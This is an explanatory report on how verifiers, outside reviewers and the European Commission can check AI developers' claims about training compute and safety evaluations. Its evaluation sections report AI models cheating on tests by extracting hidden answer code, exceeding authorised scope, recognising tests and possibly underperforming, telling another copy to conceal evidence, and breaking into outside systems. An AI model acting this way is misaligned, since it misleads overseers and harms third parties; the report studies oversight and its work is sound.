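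The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. A cautious verifier would assume a high figure, because otherwise a developer with very efficient software could fit an undeclared run into the time it saved. At 50% utilisation, the declared run needs only 20 million chip-hours, and the unexplained time grows to 23.2 million. An honest developer with slow software would then appear to be hiding a run. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved and, if necessary, helping the developer speed up its code.

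Power meters could narrow the range by helping to show whether the cluster was working during the missing 38 days, since an idle chip draws less power than a busy one. A few ordinary meters would cover a whole building, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. The verifier would also need seals, cameras or inspections to make sure nobody had bypassed the meters.

It is much harder to tell from power use what the chips were calculating. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling. Meta found that its training speed for the Llama 3 models varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat a calculation because this is faster than fetching a stored result. These repeats use power but aren't counted in the 6 × parameters × tokens total, so even a perfect count of the chips'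 operations could exceed an honest declaration.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Nobody yet knows how easily a developer could fake that pattern. Compute accounting is still worth combining with reruns, because a developer that has to account for nearly all its computing has little left for forging a training record.

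Network taps would give the verifier more detail. These devices record some of the data that passes between chips or servers, and the verifier checks whether it fits the declared program. Connections between individual chips are very hard to tap because they carry terabytes per second over proprietary hardware. Connections between servers are slower and more accessible, but a single tap could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to record random samples, and researchers still need a reliable way to work out from the samples which program the cluster ran.

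*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML, 2026) describes a method meant to provide raw evidence of what a known cluster did, using the data entering and leaving the whole cluster. Someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed, and the method doesn't address hidden clusters.

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical on certain machines. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. These chips could still run models that answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the data that a large distributed training run requires. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft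 treaty, would require operators to switch off any chips for which verification methods can't provide enough assurance. Inspectors or an approved mechanism would confirm that the chips stay off.

### Security features inside the chips

A chip could record the work it does. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The certificate would give the verifier direct evidence about the computation, instead of leaving them to infer it from power use or network traffic. Confidential Computing, the chip feature behind trusted execution environments, would also allow agreed tests on the results.

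Developers have released a limited open-source version of such certificates, and several chip companies sell or have announced chips with Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The pilot was about confidential safety evaluations and didn't check the size of a training run.

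Chip security also has a poor record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Software updates can't fix every flaw, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator might still accept data from today's chips as supporting evidence if the company it is questioning has little incentive to attack its own hardware.

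Most of the technical methods need pilots on real clusters. Baker and colleagues propose that expert teams then attack the equipment before anyone mass-produces it. When they wrote in 2025, most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no research. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on secure devices that attach to AI chips, and announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version of these devices could be designed and tested in under two years.

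### Employees and hidden data centres

Someone at the company would know what the cluster did during the missing 38 days. If it had trained a second model, engineers would have prepared and monitored the run, managers would have approved it, and data centre staff might have noticed the load. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A verifier can interview staff separately and compare their accounts with the job log. The verifier can also give them a safe way to report a false declaration.

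Employees may not know that anything is wrong, so the verifier should show them the claims about their own work. The engineer who ran the data generation jobs, for instance, would know whether they took two days or thirty-eight. Baker and colleagues suggest that an employee could read these claims on a guarded computer while representatives of both sides stay in the room without seeing the screen. To protect whistleblowers, the company could send all relevant staff to a nearby office of the verifier for visits of equal length, so nobody would stand out by going or by staying longer.

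These methods need little new technology, and financial regulators already use them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information helps secure, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. But a developer could share the secret with only a few loyal people, and it may need fewer of them as AI does more of the engineering. Interviews that all agree with the job log are therefore fairly weak evidence that the log is complete.

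Employees may also be the best source on data centres that the developer never declared. Equipment in a known cluster can't detect a second cluster elsewhere. Satellite images might reveal one, but Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable because so few companies make them. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory and check samples later. Nvidia shipped an estimated half a million H100s in 2023 and was expected to ship up to 2 million in 2024, so a tracking system that starts late has to find many existing chips. Any tracking system also needs a rule about which chips to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

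### Training in many stages

The hypothetical developer declared one run on one cluster, but training may be spread over several clusters and stages. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large run together. A verifier that looks at each data centre separately might see only unremarkable jobs, so it has to add up the computing used for each model across all of them.

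In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Suppose the invented model generates 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. The training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, and generating the answers takes another 8 × 10²⁴. This stage alone slightly exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer that declared only the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the total.

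Reinforcement learning is also harder to verify by rerunning segments. Choi and colleagues' protocol fixes the order of the data before training starts, which is impossible when the model generates the data during training. The verifier could still rerun a segment if the developer saved the generated answers, their scores and the version of the model that produced them. But the verifier would lose an important defence against forgery, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data.

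Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the size of a training run a poor guide to the model's abilities. Training a student model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the invented 400-billion-parameter model generated all those tokens, that took another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the student's own training compute. The total is still below the EU threshold, even though the larger model's training compute was well above it.

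The verifier should ask the developer to list every earlier model whose weights or outputs were used to make the new one, who trained each model, and how much computing each stage used. If another company trained one of those models, the developer may not know the figures, and the verifier would have to ask that company too.

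## How can a reported safety evaluation be checked?

A developer can describe a training run truthfully and still publish a misleading test score, because the score depends on how testers ran the model as well as on the model. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model succeeded in 12% of 200 trials on a test of dangerous biological skills. To check that figure, a verifier has to find out how the developer produced it and, if possible, run the test again.

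### What a score depends on

Developers often test several versions of a model during training, so the version that scored 12% may not be the one they released. If the developer left safeguards on during the test, some of the 176 failures may be refusals, which are weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The harness (the software, tools and rules around the model during a test) determines whether the model can run code, search the web or keep notes on its earlier work.

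The number of attempts can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds in 12% of single attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, including how to score attempts in which the model cheats or the software crashes.

Finally, the score depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Better prompts, more computation or a little extra training can raise a score, and a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to try them.

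| Condition | Question to the developer | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which checkpoint did you test, when, and how does it differ from the released model? | Test log with checkpoint identifiers; release log |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusal training were active? | Test configuration; list of refused prompts |
| Harness | Which tools, memory settings and token limits did the model have? | Harness code, with its version history |
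| Attempts | How many attempts did each task get, and did you report the first, the best or the average? | Log of every attempt, including abandoned ones |
| Scoring rule | Who or what judged success, and how did you score cheating and crashes? | Scoring instructions; full transcripts |
| Elicitation | Which prompts, settings and extra training did you try, and what did each do to the score? | Dated experiment records; staff time and computing spent |

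Elicitation is the hardest condition to check from records, because logs contain only the prompts that the developer tried. The verifier can try its own prompts, and a much higher score would show that the developer's elicitation was incomplete.

One of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, would be a good subject for such questions. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra did so in 0% of cases. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra also ran without its safeguards, and how many cases there were. The number matters because zero violations in 50 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

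### The same model with very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

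The amount of reasoning the testers allowed also affected Astra's score, but mostly in the Standard harness, where it scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on "max". With the Provider Adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $7,000 less than the one that scored 62.7%.

Both scores are accurate. A buyer comparing models from different companies would want the Standard score, because all the models are tested under the same conditions. The higher score would be more useful to a verifier worried about a dangerous ability, because people who misuse a model can choose their own software. A developer that tested such an ability only with a minimal harness could truthfully report 63% for something the model can do almost every time.

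Mixing the two scores also produces a false comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the outlet itself had published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness mattered for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), where the two settings were the retained reasoning and the condensed conversations.

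The scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

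METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

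METR considered none of these numbers robust. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A developer that ran the same test could truthfully have published any of the three figures, so a verifier should ask for the score under each treatment of cheating. It should also ask for the exact task instructions, because METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

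### A rerun that gives a different answer

Suppose the verifier reruns the biology test from the system card and gets 20% in 200 trials instead of 12%. That is 40 successes against the developer's 24. If the model's real success rate was the same both times, the best estimate of it is 64 out of 400, or 16%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck, is then

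√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.037.

The gap of 8 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

A rerun result of 20% justifies questioning the developer but not accusing it, because a system card may report many tests. If the verifier reran twenty of them and every reported score was honest, there would still be about a 45% chance of at least one gap this unlikely between a reported score and its rerun. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all twenty at 5%, the verifier would have to flag this result only if the rerun reached about 24%, instead of 20%.

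The gap between the two results may have a simple explanation. If the verifier's harness let the model try again once after a failure, a 12% success rate would rise to almost 23%. The two sides may also have scored the answers differently. The verifier can check this second possibility by asking for the developer's 200 transcripts and applying its own scoring rule to them. If the developer had marked 16 partly correct answers as failures, that would account for the whole gap.

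The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer used 20 biology questions ten times each and the verifier wrote 20 new ones, the results might differ because the new questions are easier. If doubt remains, each side could run 1,000 new trials on the same questions and settings. If they got 12% and 20% again, luck would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce a gap that large only about once in a million times.

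The verifier should also look at all twenty tests together. If its scores were higher than the developer's in 18 of them, even by small amounts, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 5,000 times. This would suggest that the developer had used a different method, such as weaker prompts or a stricter scoring rule. The verifier still wouldn't know whether the developer had chosen that method to get low scores.

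### What each kind of access can confirm

A verifier needs access to the model to rerun a test, and can compare transcripts only if the developer provides them. A regulator may be able to require both, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, but most outside reviewers need the developer's permission.

| Access | What a reviewer could confirm about the 12% | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
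| Public documents | Whether the system card states the test conditions and reasons sensibly from the score | Whether the score matches the logs |
| Written answers and unpublished documents | Whether the developer can give a detailed, consistent account of the test | Whether the documents are genuine and complete |
| The model itself | Whether a rerun gives a similar score | Whether other versions, or tests the developer left out, gave worse results |
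| Logs, checkpoints, code and staff | How the developer ran the test and what else it ran | Whether people at the company had coordinated a deception |

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe how much confidence an audit provides, which depends on more than access. At the lower levels, auditors can mainly judge a particular system. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures.

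The wider view matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before release. An audit limited to the public model could confirm the 12% and miss a more capable version that employees already use. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For instance, if the developer gave the model a new tool for designing DNA sequences, the verifier would have to repeat the biology test.

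### What outside reviewers have found

METR's website lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, includes an unusually full account of how METR and Anthropic exchanged information.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's automated tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

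Five of the 16 employees had initially given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But in correspondence with METR, the company revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought the chance was below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

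Even the fifteen answers were weak evidence. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on outside evidence, such as its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

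METR began the review on March 6, when Anthropic shared unpublished material, and could question Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. It sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it sent two final versions, one of which reflected the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer explanation of the missing answer. The exchange took less than eight weeks and exposed a false statement that no reader of the public report could have found.

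METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. For that review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and supplied five passages missing from the public text. METR reviewed the original report of February 11 and a revised version it received on March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

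METR has also sent written questions to OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that METR's test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part. Written answers can cover things METR can't test, such as how the company trained the model, but METR often has to take the developer's word for them.

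A developer's fixes also need checking. In another pilot, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment of Anthropic, including internal data on unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

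People can disagree about whether a developer has met a threshold of this kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. The company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, thinks it already has.

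Readers can't check much of the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster too. The concern is reasonable, but readers now have to trust METR about the evidence instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent and competent.

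### When the model recognises the test

Rerunning an evaluation can confirm the reported score without revealing the model's real ability. If a model recognises a biology test and deliberately fails some questions, the developer and the verifier might both get 12% because the model behaved the same way both times, even though it could have scored higher.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Evaluators can look for deliberate failure by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. In 2025, an automated review of this text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

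The chain of thought is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR therefore credited OpenAI for refraining from training against the chain of thought. A verifier should ask whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, even by accident, and request the reward rules for each stage. The verifier should also ask whether it will see the raw text. OpenAI gave METR the raw text for Sol, but ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved for Astra.

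METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade the monitors. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A clean result like Astra's 0% is therefore ambiguous without further evidence, because either a well-behaved model or one that recognised the test could produce it.

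METR thinks a traditional test shortly before release can't settle this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case, citing OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that a test of the final model could not have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. A reviewer that can test earlier checkpoints and read records of internal incidents can look for when bad behaviour disappeared and ask what the developer changed in training at that time.

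### Reviewers who need the developer's permission

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions, but warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's review in May and didn't use it, but even an unused veto might encourage a reviewer to soften its criticism.

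Payment creates another conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund its evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

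The main remedy companies offered in 2026 was the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised his company would do the same.

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

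OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo's arrangement is fairly detailed and differs in important ways from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
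| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
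| Publication | Anthropic has given up its right to block it | Two reports; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture; METR may comment on them | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

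The other arrangements at OpenAI are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI called the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

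Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

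By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept the September promise, though with only one evaluator, and OpenAI had not kept it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge but may satisfy the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment that six companies signed in September. It's too early to judge the results of either programme. McCandlish described METR's November assessment of Anthropic as separate from the new arrangement, so its findings don't show how well embedding works.

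OpenAI's rule about formal confirmation could still be useful in a clarification procedure. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that the company had dropped an alarming test. Under the rule, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone, but it could ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions. Readers could then decide how much to hold the refusal against the company.

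## What can the European Commission demand, and what happened when it first asked?

Unlike METR and Apollo Research, which can examine only what a developer has agreed to show them, the European Commission can demand information without the developer's agreement. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, sent its first formal questions later that month. By early December the companies had replied, and OpenAI and Anthropic had received a second round of questions, but the Commission had announced no stronger measure.

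### The steps in the Act

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to escalate in order: requests for information, evaluations and measures. Optional talks can come before each of them, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | 91, 92, 93 | Talk to the provider before using a formal power | Optional each time |
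| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and written answers | To assess compliance, or to supply the scientific panel |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | Inadequate information, or a suspected systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
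| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach |

A provider that cooperates in informal talks may avoid a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some.

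A request for information is a clarification request with legal force. The European Commission's *Article 91*, as it stood on July 27, 2026, lets the Commission ask for the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, such as technical documentation, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider has to reply, and the Commission can fine it for an answer that is correct but incomplete. The provider's lawyers may supply the answer, but the company remains responsible for errors and omissions.

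Article 91 of the Act requires "a period within which the information is to be provided" but lets the Commission choose its length. Public accounts of the first requests give no deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone answered late.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also start the procedure. It can submit a reasoned request for the Commission to question a provider, or issue a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a systemic risk. After a qualified alert, the AI Office may evaluate the model without first finding the provider's written answers inadequate.

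Under Article 89, companies that build products on someone else's model may complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. A complaint doesn't establish liability, but it can supply the facts for an inquiry, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq. For example, a company that pays for access to a model might notice that the model doesn't behave as documented. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

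An evaluation under Article 92 is the closest thing to an inspection in the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can ask for access through an API, the interface other software uses to interact with a model, and even for source code. API access would let the AI Office rerun a reported test, but it would have to request the original test's logs under Article 91.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies granting access voluntarily, and The Decoder reported that access was harder to get from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Other governments can also block access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models itself, but according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* it waited months for access because the United States temporarily stopped exports. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. A US provider that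 received an Article 92 request during an American export ban could not comply with both.

The measures in Article 93 range from an order to comply with the Act to the recall of a model. Under the article as adopted in 2024, the Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them legally binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour, and warns that providers would learn that the AI Office avoids confrontation if it accepted vague assurances. A commitment to run all hacking tests on machines with no internet connection would be fairly easy to check, unlike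 a promise to improve containment.

The 3% ceiling applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. ZDFheute puts the maximum for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on its 2025 figures, and Christoph puts Alphabet's above €9 billion. Since the Commission uses the previous year's turnover, a fast-growing company's maximum lags behind its current turnover.

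Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1% or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million. Mondaq appears to be right, because Article 101, as adopted, lists failure to answer among the offences that carry the higher maximum. The 1% figure appears in Article 99, where it applies to false statements to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

Under the Act, failing to answer is itself an offence, as Baker and colleagues suggest for international verification. The Act doesn't tell the Commission to presume some other violation when a provider stays silent, but silence can lead to escalation much as such a presumption would, because missing information is also a ground for an evaluation.

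Providers have procedural rights too. Article 94 refers to general EU product rules, under which an authority must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. The Commission can shorten this period in an emergency. Before it fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's side. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

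### A different procedure for AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. According to the European Commission, amendments in 2026 made the AI Office the central overseer of systems built on general-purpose models. The Office is solely responsible for systems whose maker also provides the underlying model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

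Articles 75 and 75a set out the procedure for these systems, which according to Mondaq differs in important ways from the one for models. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there. It can also request information in two ways. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A request made by formal decision is stricter, and the Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete answer.

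Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no power to inspect premises. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. Fortune did not name the legal basis, but its description fits Article 75a better than Articles 91 to 93. When a question is about a model, the AI Office may therefore have to rely on whistleblowers to learn what employees know.

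The first requests to model providers made the distinction harder to follow. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges the provider to reply, although a reader who knows Article 75 might take the title to mean that answering was voluntary. According to Euractiv, the Commission responds to silence with a new request and can fine the company if that also goes unanswered. It took this approach under the Digital Services Act in 2024, when it followed a first request to Microsoft with a binding one (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). A provider that ignored the first AI Act request would therefore probably have received a stricter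 one before any fine, but every company replied.

### The first requests

The Commission first heard about the summer's most serious incidents from the companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each told it privately that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and then made the news public. In a Reuters report of July 31, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who expected more information from both companies and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The Commission gained the power to do so on August 2.

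The best available date for the first formal requests is August 24, given by Mätzler, whose clients are the kind of company that received them. Mondaq gives August 29, a Saturday, but that is too late because Euractiv reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) included confirmation from a Commission spokesman the same day. The Commission made its own announcement on September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

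The accounts also differ on who received which questions. In Borak's report, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia answer questions about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq describe two sets of requests, one about safety, sent to developers of the most advanced models, and one about copyright, sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't taken part in informal talks about compliance.

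The two-set version is more convincing because it explains why these companies received a request. It also fits an October 9 speech in which Virkkunen said that the safety questions went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Mätzler gives a slightly different version, in which providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Some companies may well have received both sets. The figure of 30 therefore shows how widely the Commission checked for missing training data summaries, but not how many developers had to explain their safety practices.

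The two sets also require very different kinds of checking. Anyone can see whether a company has published its training data summary, so the Commission already knew that these recipients were missing something. It couldn't tell from public documents whether an advanced developer's safety practices were adequate.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** How does the provider protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal it? Do its models run in environments that they can't break out of?
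- **External evaluation.** How much access do outside testers get, and what does the provider do with their safety recommendations?
- **Monitoring.** How does the provider watch what people do with the model after release?

These are mostly questions about practices, and the AI Office can later check the answers against the facts of an incident. If a provider wrote in September that its test environments had no route to the internet, and a leaked log showed such a route, the provider could be fined for giving a false answer.

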